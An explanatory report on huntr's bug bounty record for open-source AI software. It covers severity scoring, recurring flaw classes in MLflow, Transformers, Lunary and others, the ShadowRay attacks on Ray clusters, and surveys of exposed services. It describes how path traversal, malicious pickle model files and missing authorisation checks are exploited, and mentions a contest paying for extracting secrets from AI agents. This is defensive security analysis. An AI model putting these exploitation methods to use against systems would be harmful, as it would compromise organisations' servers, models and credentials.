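# What huntr's record shows about the security of the AI software supply chain

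## What is huntr's record, and how was it produced?

Huntr was a bug bounty platform, a website that pays outside researchers for finding security flaws in other people's software. From 2023 to the summer of 2026, it paid for reports of flaws in open-source software used to build, train and run AI models. It published more than 700 of these flaws as CVE records, public entries that each give one flaw a unique number. The reports and CVE records from those years make up huntr's record. They are evidence about the AI software supply chain, meaning the third-party libraries, tools, servers and model files that go into an AI system.

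### The software in an AI system

A company that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions might start with an openly available model and train it further on old support tickets, using a training framework such as PyTorch. Its engineers try many settings and log each attempt in an experiment tracker such as MLflow, a web server that often also stores the finished models. Training produces a file that contains the model's weights and, in some formats, code that runs when the file is loaded. A serving engine such as vLLM or Ollama loads the file and answers requests to the model. Staff and customers use the model through a chat front end, which handles logins, uploaded documents and past conversations.

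The company wrote almost none of this software, and a flaw in one part can expose the others. When the security company Protect AI announced in August 2023 that it had bought huntr, it used MLflow as its example. Its researchers had found a flaw that let an attacker choose which files the MLflow server opened, and from there take over a cloud account and steal the models in it. The attack doesn't depend on how the model behaves or what anyone types into it.

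### CVE records and severity scores

The CVE Program keeps the public list of CVE records, but it authorises other organisations, called CVE numbering authorities (CNAs), to issue most of the numbers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks CVE counts, the CNA for a record is typically the vendor of the affected product or an outside security research organisation. Huntr was an outside organisation for nearly all the software it covered. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in published CVE records and adds scores and product data, which many security scanners use to issue warnings.

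A CVE record normally includes a CWE class, a standard category for the mistake that caused the flaw. CWE-22, for example, is path traversal, in which a program accepts a file name from a user without checking that the file is inside the permitted folder.

It also carries a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above critical. In version 3, the one that matters most here, an assessor answers eight questions. Four concern the attack: where the attacker must be, how hard the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a victim has to do something. One, called Scope, asks whether the damage crosses into something under a different security authority. The last three ask how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. Each answer has a fixed weight, and where Scope does not change, the formula is:

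- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal, with a maximum of 10

Suppose anyone on the network can run commands on a server without logging in. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are all fully lost, so each gets a value of 0.56, and the impact is 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, and the score comes to 9.8, which is critical. If the attacker must already have access to the machine, the first 0.85 becomes 0.55 and the score falls to 8.4, which is high. For a library, whether the attacker needs that access depends on which program calls it, and a report often doesn't specify the program.

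Assessors therefore disagree about scores. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) examines four huntr reports that also had an NVD score, and the two scores differed on three of them. The widest gap was for a missing password check when a user changes an account's e-mail address, which huntr scored 8.1 and the NVD scored 3.5. Huntr assumed that the attacker would go on to take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. Four reports are too few to give a rate, but in a larger audit by the NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev as of 11/04/2024* (2024), huntr's answers matched the NVD's on 239 of 320 individual metrics, or 74.7%. Although that audit covers huntr's earlier work on general software, it is still a good reason to treat any single huntr score as approximate, especially near a boundary between severity bands.

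### From all open source to AI only

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020, at huntr.dev, as a bounty platform for all kinds of open-source software. The CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021) announced in April of that year that huntr had become a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and could issue CVE numbers for flaws in third-party code reported to it. According to Protect AI, huntr was the fifth-largest CNA in 2022 and had a network of more than ten thousand researchers.

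Protect AI narrowed huntr to AI. Huntr told the maintainers of other open-source projects, who look after the code and decide on fixes, that it could no longer handle reports for them. It honoured outstanding bounties on their software only until 30 November 2023. Huntr still accepted ordinary software flaws if they affected AI systems, but a flaw that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data could earn up to ten times the usual bounty. The first contest, on Hugging Face's Transformers library, offered $50,000.

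The AI programme issued its CVE numbers under a separate CNA name, so its records are easy to tell apart from the earlier ones. In July 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks acquired huntr, and a year later the open-source programme had ended.

### How a report became a CVE record

A researcher might find, for example, that any user of a chat front end could read private files on its server. huntr's *Participation Guidelines* required the project to be on huntr's list of targets and the researcher to show the attack working on a self-hosted copy. The researcher submitted the report through a form, with a proof of concept (a script or set of commands that carries out the attack) and the exact installation settings. At this stage, only the researcher, the maintainers and huntr's staff could see the report.

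Huntr then invited the maintainers to confirm or reject the flaw. If they did not answer, huntr's team decided within 45 days. If the flaw was confirmed, the researcher received a bounty and, where applicable, a CVE number. Maintainers could object to a CVE number, and huntr generally deferred to them, but it reserved the right to overrule them when it saw a significant risk to many users. A maintainer or the researcher could also earn a bounty by writing the fix.

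Huntr scheduled the report and any CVE record for automatic publication 90 days after submission, unless the maintainers asked for a reasonable extension. The deadline did not depend on a fix, so a flaw could become public while every copy of the software still had it.

According to huntr, either a maintainer or a huntr employee had approved each CVE record. This makes the CVE records stronger evidence than the larger set of reports they came from, but reviewing reports also created work for maintainers who had often not asked for it. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) reports a survey in which 90 maintainers rated the benefits and difficulties of reviewing such reports. The difficulties they rated worst were researchers who cared mainly about money or CVE numbers, and pressure to review. Most of these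 maintainers knew huntr from before it focused on AI, and some had used other bounty programmes, so the survey tells us more about bounty programmes in general than about AI projects.

Huntr usually classed a flaw as informational, which meant it got no CVE record, if an attacker could not exploit it remotely. This covered most command injection in locally installed libraries, as well as local libraries that open pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that many people have used for models, and loading a pickle file can run code. Either kind of flaw could still qualify for a CVE record if the software exposed it over a network.

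Huntr ran a separate programme for model files. It offered up to $1,500 for flaws involving pickle files and up to $3,000 for other formats, but during the programme's trial phase it could not confirm whether a finding would get a CVE number or when it would become public. The public record may therefore be weakest on some of the flaws most specific to AI.

### Size and severity

By June 2026 huntr had published 758 CVE records on AI software. Of these, 154 were critical and 372 were high severity, together 69% of the total. The average severity score was 7.3. Reports then in review could add a few more before the programme shut at the end of July.

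*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) is the main academic study of this material and presents preliminary results from 6,427 huntr reports. Because huntr offered no full list to download, Ayala and Garcia found AI projects through its list of targets and its page of recent disclosures, covering 30 September 2023 to 25 February 2025. They collected up to 100 of the most recent reports for each project. For comparison, they gathered reports on other software from projects with disclosures between September 2021 and September 2023. The total of 6,427 covers both AI and other software. It includes reports that reviewers had rejected or marked as spam, so many of the reports never described a confirmed flaw.

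In that collection, 72% of the AI flaws with a severity rating were high or critical. The table compares this with the CVE records from both of huntr's programmes and with the figures for the whole NVD in 2022 that Ayala and Garcia used for comparison.

| Collection | Critical | High | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntr's CVE records on AI software, 2023 to June 2026 (758) | 20% | 49% | 69% |
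| AI flaws in Ayala and Garcia | 23.6% | 48.6% | 72.2% |
| Huntr's CVE records from its general programme, from 2021 (1,582) | 10% | 41% | 51% |
| All NVD entries in 2022, as given by Ayala and Garcia | no separate band | no separate band | 24.6% |

The comparison in the last row is probably unfair. It shows flaws in AI software as about three times as likely to be serious as flaws in other software. But the NVD figures have no critical band, which suggests that they come from version 2 of CVSS, an older scale that lacked one and tended to give the same flaws lower scores.

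Huntr's own earlier programme is a better baseline, because the platform and much of the procedure were the same. In that programme, 51% of CVE records were high or critical. Feng and colleagues sampled 240 huntr reports from the platform's launch to March 2024, preserving the original mix of severities, and exactly half were high or critical. A gap of about 18 percentage points remains between huntr's AI records and its general ones. Differences in the software may explain part of this gap. The new rewards may also have contributed, by giving researchers a reason to look for the most serious flaws and to describe them in the most serious terms.

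### Why the counts do not measure insecurity

The text editor vim had the most CVE records in the general programme. Vim is a large, old program written in C, automated testing finds many memory errors in code of that kind, and huntr paid for reports of them. The high count therefore doesn't show that vim was the least secure open-source program.

The same caution applies to the projects with the most CVE records in the AI programme. They include Lunary, a tool for monitoring applications that use language models; lollms-webui, a web interface for running models at home; and AnythingLLM, a chat front end. These projects are small compared with PyTorch or vLLM. A researcher can install one in an afternoon and try familiar web attacks, and a small team may not have fixed the obvious vulnerabilities. Also, when no maintainer was involved, huntr marked any report without a clear real-world impact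 as informational, so a project that answered its reports could end up with more CVE records than one that ignored them.

Software outside huntr's list of targets has no entries, however secure or insecure it is. The list left out anything that Protect AI owned or maintained. According to SecurityWeek's *Eight Vulnerabilities Disclosed in the AI Development Supply Chain*, the company found flaws through its own scanning software and its bounty hunters, and in January 2024 it launched Guardian, a product that used the scanner to control which models a customer let in. Every alarming flaw in open-source AI software helped make the case for such a product. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the company's choice of targets and its general statements about risk. It does not make the flaws false, since others can test a published report that includes a working attack.

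A CVE record shows that a maintainer or huntr's staff judged a specific version of a program to have a specific flaw. When the same mistake appears in many unrelated projects, it is also evidence about how people write AI software. Ranking projects by their number of CVE records, or comparing AI software with all other software, would require knowing how hard people had searched each for flaws, and nobody recorded that.

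### The refusal by Apache, and the end of the programme

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after several hundred open-source projects, used to read huntr's reports on its software as a courtesy, although they bypassed its own procedure. It ended that arrangement in *huntr.com discontinued*, writing that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". The foundation suggested the closing of other bounty programmes and the spread of language models as possible causes. It said that most of the reports it now received by any route involved a language model in some way, but that those from huntr seemed especially sloppy. Huntr also lacked a good interface for managing reports in bulk, and did not reply when the foundation told it of the decision. Researchers could resubmit their findings through Apache's official channel, without a bounty.

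Other programmes had the same trouble. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 because of fake and AI-generated reports (TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). In October Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty programme for a similar reason, according to *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* (Arntz, 2026).

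Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* gave a different explanation for the closure. It blamed the bounty model for slow reviews, duplicate reports and arguments over CVSS scores, and did not mention AI-written reports. The company wanted to spare researchers and maintainers the work of manual review. The two accounts are compatible, since a flood of weak reports would make all of those problems worse. Huntr replaced the old programme with competitions in which contestants attack AI agents that huntr sets up. Its new owner, Palo Alto Networks, also had a commercial interest in huntr. Huntr said of the acquisition that the two were joining forces to help strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security product.

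huntr stopped accepting new open-source reports on 30 June 2026 and locked the programme on 31 July. Any report it had not finished processing by then stays private and earns no bounty. An unknown number of flaws, some perhaps serious, are therefore missing from the record. Researchers and maintainers could reach their old reports until 30 August, and huntr did not guarantee any access after the end of October.

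The CVE records are safer because the CVE List does not depend on huntr's website, but many of them link to a huntr page for the technical details. Copies elsewhere are patchy. For example, Vulners, an outside index of security flaws, has entries for huntr reports from March 2026 that contain little more than a title and a note that the report is not public.

The model-file programme was to stay open for the time being, but after the relaunch the menu on huntr's site listed challenges and no longer showed that programme. One challenge, *Inside Job*, offered $15,000 for getting secrets out of three AI agents and had one hard rule, humans only. The public will probably see little of what contestants find, because huntr's *Participation Terms* require them to assign their findings to Palo Alto Networks and not disclose them to anyone else.

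## Which flaws recur in AI software, and how do they work?

Most flaws in huntr's record are ordinary software mistakes that security researchers have known about for decades. A smaller group depends on something specific to AI, most often a model file that can run code.

### How the flaws are distributed

Path traversal is the most common class in Ayala and Garcia's AI reports, at 11.3%. Improper access control, where a program lets users do things they have no right to do, accounts for 7.6%. Denial of service, where an attacker makes a program unavailable, accounts for 5.9%, and command injection, where a server runs a command containing text from a user, accounts for 5.5%. Stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker leaves a script on a web page and it runs in other visitors' browsers, is fifth at 4.2%. No class dominates, and these five together make up about 35% of the flaws.

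Ayala and Garcia note that this doesn't match the Top Ten ML Security Risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security problems. That list mostly covers attacks on models and their training data. A company that prepared only for those attacks would miss many of the flaws huntr's researchers reported.

The percentages depend partly on how people label a flaw. The CWE system has separate numbers for several kinds of path traversal, and one flaw can fit more than one class. NVD's *CVE-2023-6976* (2023) covers an MLflow flaw that let attackers write files outside the permitted folder, which huntr labeled a dangerous file upload. Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting mlflow package* (2023) labels the same flaw path traversal. Another MLflow flaw let attackers overwrite any file on the server, but SonicWall's *MLflow CVE-2023-6018* reports that it is labeled command injection.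 Path traversal's share is therefore probably higher than 11.3%.

In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this problem by reading each report and grouping the flaws by root cause. They used huntr, public databases and security companies to collect flaws reported since late 2022 in active language-model projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. Two researchers labelled the flaws and a third settled disagreements. The final set has 529 flaws in 77 projects.

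Huntr supplied 348 of the 529, about two-thirds, so the study doesn't independently confirm huntr's record. It is closer to a more careful sorting of much the same material.

| Root cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, all variants | 121 | 23% |
| Injection of commands, code, scripts or database queries | 91 | 17% |
| Improper access control | 76 | 14% |
| Use of an outside address or file that an attacker controls | 43 | 8% |
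| Calculation errors and unhandled conditions | 32 | 6% |
| Uncontrolled use of memory or other resources | 23 | 4% |
| Other ordinary flaws | 45 | 9% |
| Unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets | 54 | 10% |
| Unchecked use of a model's output | 24 | 5% |
| Flaws in tools for managing models | 16 | 3% |
| Flaws in training across several machines | 4 | 1% |

Wang and colleagues class the first seven rows (81.5% of the total) as ordinary software flaws and the last four (18.5%) as specific to language models. With the variants merged, path traversal's share is about twice its share in Ayala and Garcia's list, and the three largest groups make up 54% of the flaws.

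The 18.5% depends on which flaws count as specific to language models. It includes 16 flaws in model-management tools, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge come from traditional kinds of attack. Of these, 13 are access-control failures. Without the 16, the share falls to 15.5%.

Only 24 flaws involve text that a model writes. LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to documents, ran Python code that a model generated, so an attacker who could influence the prompt could run code on the server. In LangChain, a library for building applications around models, a crafted prompt could make the model write a harmful database query, which the library then ran.

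Wang and colleagues also counted the flaws by type of software:

| Type of software | Projects | Flaws | Flaws per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat front ends and other applications | 21 | 210 | 10.0 |
| Logging and model management | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Agent frameworks | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Serving engines | 9 | 21 | 2.3 |
| Frameworks that find documents for a model | 2 | 21 | 10.5 |
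| All other types | 13 | 45 | 3.5 |

The first two rows contain 63% of the flaws. Many of these programs are web servers with accounts, projects and file uploads, so common web mistakes can occur in many places. Serving engines have far fewer flaws per project, though bounty hunters may have spent less time on them.

### Path traversal

MLflow keeps trained models and other results in folders on a server. When a user asks for a file, the server adds the file's name to the path of the permitted folder and opens the file at the resulting path. On most systems, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a name with enough of them leads out of the permitted folder to any file that the server program can open. A complete path from the top of the disk can have the same effect.

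The usual defence is to check the name first. MLflow had a function for this, and seven endpoints relied on it, according to a huntr report copied by Vulners. An endpoint is a server address that accepts one kind of request, and these seven listed, downloaded or wrote files. *BF Specification of CVE-2023-3765*, an analysis by NIST, the US standards agency, traces one failure to the function's rule for complete paths. The rule missed Windows paths, which begin with a drive letter. Because the endpoints shared the function, this gap exposed all seven. MLflow fixed it in version 2.5.0.

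In December 2023 huntr published CVE-2023-6976, another way to bypass the same function. According to Snyk, the attacker only had to include a # in the path. Miggo's *CVE-2023-6976*, a security company's analysis of the patch, explains that the function returned a cleaned version of the path, but the server ignored it and kept using the text the user had sent. The developers had assumed that a path was safe once the program had checked it, even though the program then opened a different one. Version 2.9.2 made the server use the cleaned version.

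An attacker who can write files to a machine may also be able to run commands on it. Protect AI's *January 2024 Vulnerability Report* (2024) gives two examples. The attacker could replace the keys that control who may log in to the machine, or edit a script that runs the next time someone logs in. SecurityWeek gives this flaw a score of 8.8, and two other MLflow file-writing flaws from the same period scores of 9.8 and 9.6.

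### Model files that run code

A program that saves a model has to save both the weights, which are numbers, and the Python objects that hold them. The pickle format does this by storing instructions for rebuilding each object. When a program loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order. One kind of instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with values from the file. Pickle allows this because some objects need a special function to rebuild them. But whoever wrote the file chooses the function, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands. The commands run during loading, before the program has a finished object to inspect.

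In CVE-2023-6730, the dangerous file was not in the place where the victim would look. The flaw was in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Protect AI's *RCE and Worm Infection via Deserialization in RagRetriever Model Loading* (2023) describes the attack:

1. The attacker creates two repositories, or folders of model files, on Hugging Face's sharing site. One looks harmless and the other holds malicious pickle files.
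2. A configuration file in the harmless-looking repository points to the other one.
3. The victim loads the harmless-looking repository with RagRetriever, a part of Transformers that finds documents for a model to use in its answers.
4. Transformers follows the pointer and loads the pickle files, and the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.

The attack bypassed the scanning meant to flag unsafe files. If the victim could upload to Hugging Face, the code could also copy the malicious repository to the victim's account, where it might compromise other users. Protect AI called this a worm, but its later *February Vulnerability Report* described a worm only as a possibility.

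Transformers 4.36 fixed the flaw. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-7018*, which covers a related flaw fixed in the same version, the library now loads pickle files only if the user has set an option to trust remote code. The fix did not change pickle itself. The developers had treated the configuration file as a harmless description of a model, although it determined which code the library would run.

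Other researchers found the same weakness without huntr. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) describes how an attacker could upload a model containing a malicious pickle object to MLflow. The object's code would run on the machine of anyone who loaded the model.

Removing pickle solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues count 28 cases of unsafe deserialization, their term for loading a saved object without proper checks. They also count seven cases in which a prompt template could run code. In LiteLLM, which gives programs a single way to call many models, the template came from a model's configuration file. Another six flaws were memory errors in the code that reads model files. For example, a damaged file could make a library called GGML use memory it had failed to obtain.

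Transformers had another configuration-file flaw in 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an attacker could use an internal setting in a model's configuration file to point to their own repository. When a victim loaded the model in the standard way, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it, despite a safeguard against remote code. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

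### Missing ownership checks

Lunary lets several organisations keep separate projects on one server. To delete a project, a user sends the server a request with the project's ID. NVD's *CVE-2024-1625 Detail* explains that Lunary 0.3.0 did not check whether the project belonged to the user's organisation. An attacker could therefore delete another organisation's project by putting its ID in the request.

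Logging in establishes who a user is, but the server must still check what that user may delete. Testers can easily overlook that this check is missing. If the web page shows only a user's own projects, nobody who uses the buttons as intended will send the ID of someone else's project. The developers had in effect assumed that every request would come from those buttons.

The NVD links to a patch for the flaw. It scored the flaw 6.5, assuming the attacker needs an ordinary account, while huntr scored it 7.5, assuming none is needed. The NVD's assumption fits the description better, because the missing check is on the organisation of the user who sends the request.

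Each endpoint needs its own check, so a project can have this flaw many times. SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* reports another Lunary flaw that let users access projects in organisations where they had no rights. Wang and colleagues describe a third, which let a user create, edit or delete prompts in other organisations' datasets. This may partly explain why Lunary has so many CVE records.

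### Server-side request forgery

Suppose a chat front end summarises any web page a user links to. The server that downloads the page may be able to reach machines on the company's private network that the user cannot. If the user enters the address of one of those machines, the server may fetch a private page and show it to them. This flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and it arises here because the developers have assumed that a user is allowed to see anything the server can reach.

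Wang and colleagues count 23 flaws of this class, and SecurityWeek lists a critical one in AnythingLLM among huntr's findings. A flaw in MLflow, which Protect AI made public in March 2023, shows how they work, although Protect AI called it file inclusion. A user who registered a model could specify where the model's files were stored. Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023) explains that an attacker could give the location of a private folder, either on the MLflow server or on a remote file server that MLflow used for storage. When the attacker then requested a file from that folder, MLflow fetched it.

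MLflow's maintainers patched the flaw quickly, but a huntr user reported a way around the patch four days after the flaw became public. The patch checked for paths that started at the top of the disk, and a small change to the start of the path avoided this check. In April someone else found a second bypass, which worked only against the remote file server. Version 2.2.3 stopped all the known attacks. Huntr began to focus on AI software a few months later.

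Data downloaded from an outside address can also be dangerous. Huntr's record includes a flaw in MLflow's code for downloading remote data. Protect AI warned that an attacker who persuaded a user to choose a malicious data source could overwrite files and then run commands. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 2.9.2.

### Why the same flaws recur

One possible explanation is that developers wrote many of these tools for experiments on a single machine, and other people later put them on a network. Wang and colleagues say that many were designed for local use and lack sufficient access control. MLflow's file flaws fit this account well. Loading a model from any folder is convenient on a researcher's own laptop, where the researcher can already open those folders, but it becomes a security flaw once strangers can send requests to the server.

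Huntr's record can't properly test this explanation, because huntr usually gave a CVE record only to flaws an attacker could exploit remotely. Network services would therefore fill the record whatever the cause. The explanation also fits Lunary poorly. Lunary already had separate organisations, so its developers must have expected to need to keep users apart.

Another explanation is that developers treat model files as data. This accounts for CVE-2023-6730 and for similar flaws that HiddenLayer and others reported in later years. But it covers at most the 54 flaws in handling model files, templates and datasets, about 10% of those Wang and colleagues counted. The true share could be higher, because huntr's CVE records usually left out pickle flaws in local libraries. Even so, the explanation doesn't cover access control flaws, such as a server letting one organisation delete another's project.

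The remaining possible explanation is that people wrote ordinary web code without a thorough security review. This could explain more flaws than the others, because path traversal, injection and improper access control make up more than half of Wang and colleagues' total. It would also make AI software less unusual. Feng and colleagues' sample, which includes huntr's reports on general software, spans 59 CWE classes. Those with at least five reports include SSRF, missing authorisation and SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query).

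MLflow's later history seems to support this explanation. Intruder's *CVE-2024-3848* (2024) describes how an attacker could again use a # to get past an earlier fix. Safety's *PyPI* page covers another flaw, in which an extra decoding step undid the protection an earlier patch was meant to provide. In 2026, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-2614*, an attacker could skip the path check by tagging a model version as a prompt. Several of these patches dealt with the particular form of path in the latest report. A thorough review might have led the developers to check the file's final location instead, after all decoding.

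But MLflow also attracted an unusual amount of attention. Protect AI wrote that other people began examining the same part of the code after it publicised the first flaw. Three years later, in March and April 2026, people were still submitting reports about incomplete fixes, path traversal, pickle files and missing authorisation, according to the huntr page *mlflow / mlflow*. Huntr marked nearly all of these reports as duplicates, so they are better evidence of how many people were searching than of how many flaws remained. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ayala and Garcia compare projects with and without a security review, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

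Protect AI blamed the flaws partly on small groups of volunteers maintaining much of the basic code for AI, and its co-founder Daryan Dehghanpisheh told SecurityWeek that developers do not understand the new technology well. A shortage of people may well matter for small projects, but it is a less convincing explanation for flaws at Nvidia and Intel. Nvidia's Triton Inference Server had a file-overwriting flaw that could let an attacker run commands, and Intel's Neural Compressor had a flaw with a severity score of 10. Unfamiliar technology is also a weak explanation for path traversal, which has nothing to do with how a model works.

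Some flaws recur because one project includes another's code. ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat front end, had a critical flaw that let attackers steal sensitive files. SecurityWeek attributed the flaw to an outdated copy of Gradio, a library for building web interfaces.

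## How exposed are the systems that train and serve models?

A flaw matters only if an attacker can reach it. A path traversal flaw in an experiment tracker may never cause harm on a researcher's laptop, but on a server open to the internet it can let an attacker steal a company's models. Developers wrote much AI software for trusted networks, where everyone who can connect is supposed to be a colleague, and some of it doesn't require a login. A CVSS score is little help in judging exposure because it reflects whether an attack works over a network, not how many installations strangers can reach.

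### When running code is the product

Dask spreads Python calculations over several machines. A user's program packs its functions and data with pickle and sends them to a Dask server, which unpacks and runs them. Since loading a pickle can run code, anyone who can connect to the server can run commands on it. Huntr gave this behaviour a CVE number and a score of 9.8, and the advisory came out on 20 March 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2024-10096* (2025), last updated eight days later, lists the advisory as withdrawn because it describes intended functionality. Dask would be useless to its users if it couldn't run their code on other machines.

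A similar dispute arose over a PyTorch component that lets machines training a model together call functions on one another. In CVE-2024-5480, huntr reported that a worker machine could send the main machine any function, including one that runs any text it receives as code. Bonaccorso (2024), in *pytorch*, first filed this as a grave bug in the Debian operating system's copy of PyTorch, noting that the version said to contain a fix did not clearly have one. Four months later Bonaccorso closed the bug, writing that it looked like a non-issue and that PyTorch's developers also disputed the reported flaw. The CVE number was still valid then, though Bonaccorso hoped it would be rejected. A related CVE number was rejected because it describes known functionality of PyTorch, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804*.

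These disputes also affect research that uses huntr's reports. Wang and colleagues count CVE-2024-5480 as a real flaw, one of only four they attribute to training across several machines.

### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray, an open-source framework developed by Anyscale, divides AI work among a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs through the server that runs Ray's dashboard, and a job can be any command. The server did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run commands on the cluster.

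In late 2023 the security company Bishop Fox, the researcher Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five flaws in Ray. According to Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. It disputed the fifth, the missing check on jobs (CVE-2023-48022, scored 9.8), which is not part of huntr's record. In an argument much like the one about Dask, Anyscale said that Ray exists to run code and that its documentation told users to keep it on a controlled network. Anyscale accepted that Ray should have an authorisation feature one day, but said adding one was complex and might break existing uses.

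Attackers were already running jobs on other people's clusters. Oligo Security made the attacks public on 26 March 2024 and named them ShadowRay, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The oldest trace Oligo found dated from 5 September 2023, before anyone had disclosed the flaw. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in hundreds of clusters. On most of these clusters, attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners or opened a channel for sending further commands. The job histories showed that they had also copied files of scrambled passwords.

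The compromised machines also held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo's evidence shows that attackers could have taken these, but not that they took all of them. Oligo also estimated that the affected machines were worth almost a billion dollars, but this is the value of hardware that attackers might have controlled, not the amount lost.

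MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classes the case as an AI incident because researchers had confirmed harm, even though the developer disputed the flaw.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's scheduling feature to start a cryptocurrency-mining program on every machine in a cluster, then used the cluster to search for other exposed Ray servers. They kept CPU use to about 60% and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. They also stole credentials that gave full control of a company's database. One server gave access to 240 GB of source code, models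 and datasets. When GitHub closed the account that supplied their software, they opened another within two hours.

Oligo benefits from alarm about such attacks, but another company has also seen them. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that the security company TXOne saw several groups exploiting the same flaw in its own monitoring.

Anyscale was right that no patch could stop Ray from running code, and that strangers cannot submit jobs to a cluster on a properly closed network. A critical score also alarms users who have followed the instructions and have no fixed version to install. But a login would have blocked strangers' code while still letting Ray's users run their own. Oligo Security also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, encouraged people to make the dashboard accept connections on every network interface,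 which can open it to the internet, so it is hard to blame the exposure on careless users alone. The "disputed" label made the flaw harder to notice, because many security scanners ignore flaws that carry it.

The case against PyTorch is weaker because, in the attack huntr described, the malicious function comes from a machine taking part in the training. The attacker must already control that machine or be able to pose as it. Dask is closer to Ray, since anyone who can connect to the server can carry out the attack. Whether either is dangerous in practice depends on how people install it, which a huntr report does not cover.

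### How many public services have known flaws?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure exposure directly. From their 529 flaws they selected 233 that an attacker could exploit remotely, in 21 projects. They then proceeded as follows:

1. For each project they wrote a fingerprint, such as the words "Ollama is running" on a web page or the image in a site's icon.
2. They searched for the fingerprints in FOFA, a search engine for devices and services on the internet, and got 353,211 results.
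3. They sent a request to each address. Only 63,243 services, or 17.9%, answered.
4. They read each service's version number and compared it with the versions that each flaw affects.

Of the services that answered, 28,870 (45.6%) ran a version with at least one of the flaws. The table shows seven of the projects. Open WebUI is a chat front end, Dify and Langflow are tools for building applications around models, and RAGFlow finds documents for a model to use.

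| Project | Services that answered | With a matching flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Open WebUI | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Gradio | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| RAGFlow | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| AnythingLLM | 1,344 | 49 | 4% |
| Langflow | 987 | 40 | 4% |
| All 21 projects | 63,243 | 28,870 | 46% |

Dify, Open WebUI and Ollama account for 91.6% of the services with a matching flaw. About two-thirds of their services matched, compared with about one in ten across the other 18 projects combined. The 45.6% figure therefore mostly reflects three popular products and does not represent AI software in general. The number of known flaws in a project is also a poor predictor of its exposure. AnythingLLM has one of the largest counts in huntr's record, but hardly any of its public services ran an affected version.

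A matching version number is good evidence that a service is out of date and that strangers can reach at least part of it, but it does not prove that an attack would work. The flaw may be in a feature the owner has switched off, or may require an account the attacker does not have. Some owners fix the code without changing the version number, and some apparent services are traps that researchers set to observe attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fingerprints and version checks can both produce false matches. They also classify what attackers could do with each flaw, such as altering model files or using the graphics chips, but they did not observe these attacks.

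The method can also miss dangers. It cannot find unpublished flaws, or services on private networks that an intruder could reach from inside. It also works badly for a dispute like Ray's, where the developer released no corrected version to compare against.

Counts of exposed servers need similar care. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers on the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They took the figures from Shodan, another search engine for internet services, and note that some of the servers are traps. Fewer than a fifth of the addresses in Wang and colleagues' search responded when tested, so the number of working Ray servers may be well below 230,000. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) counted 32,723 publicly reachable Ollama addresses on 4 July 2026, about four times as many as had responded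 to Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different methods at different times, so the difference alone does not show growth.

### Which flaws have attackers used?

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). In June 2026 the catalogue contained none of huntr's CVE records, not even the critical ones.

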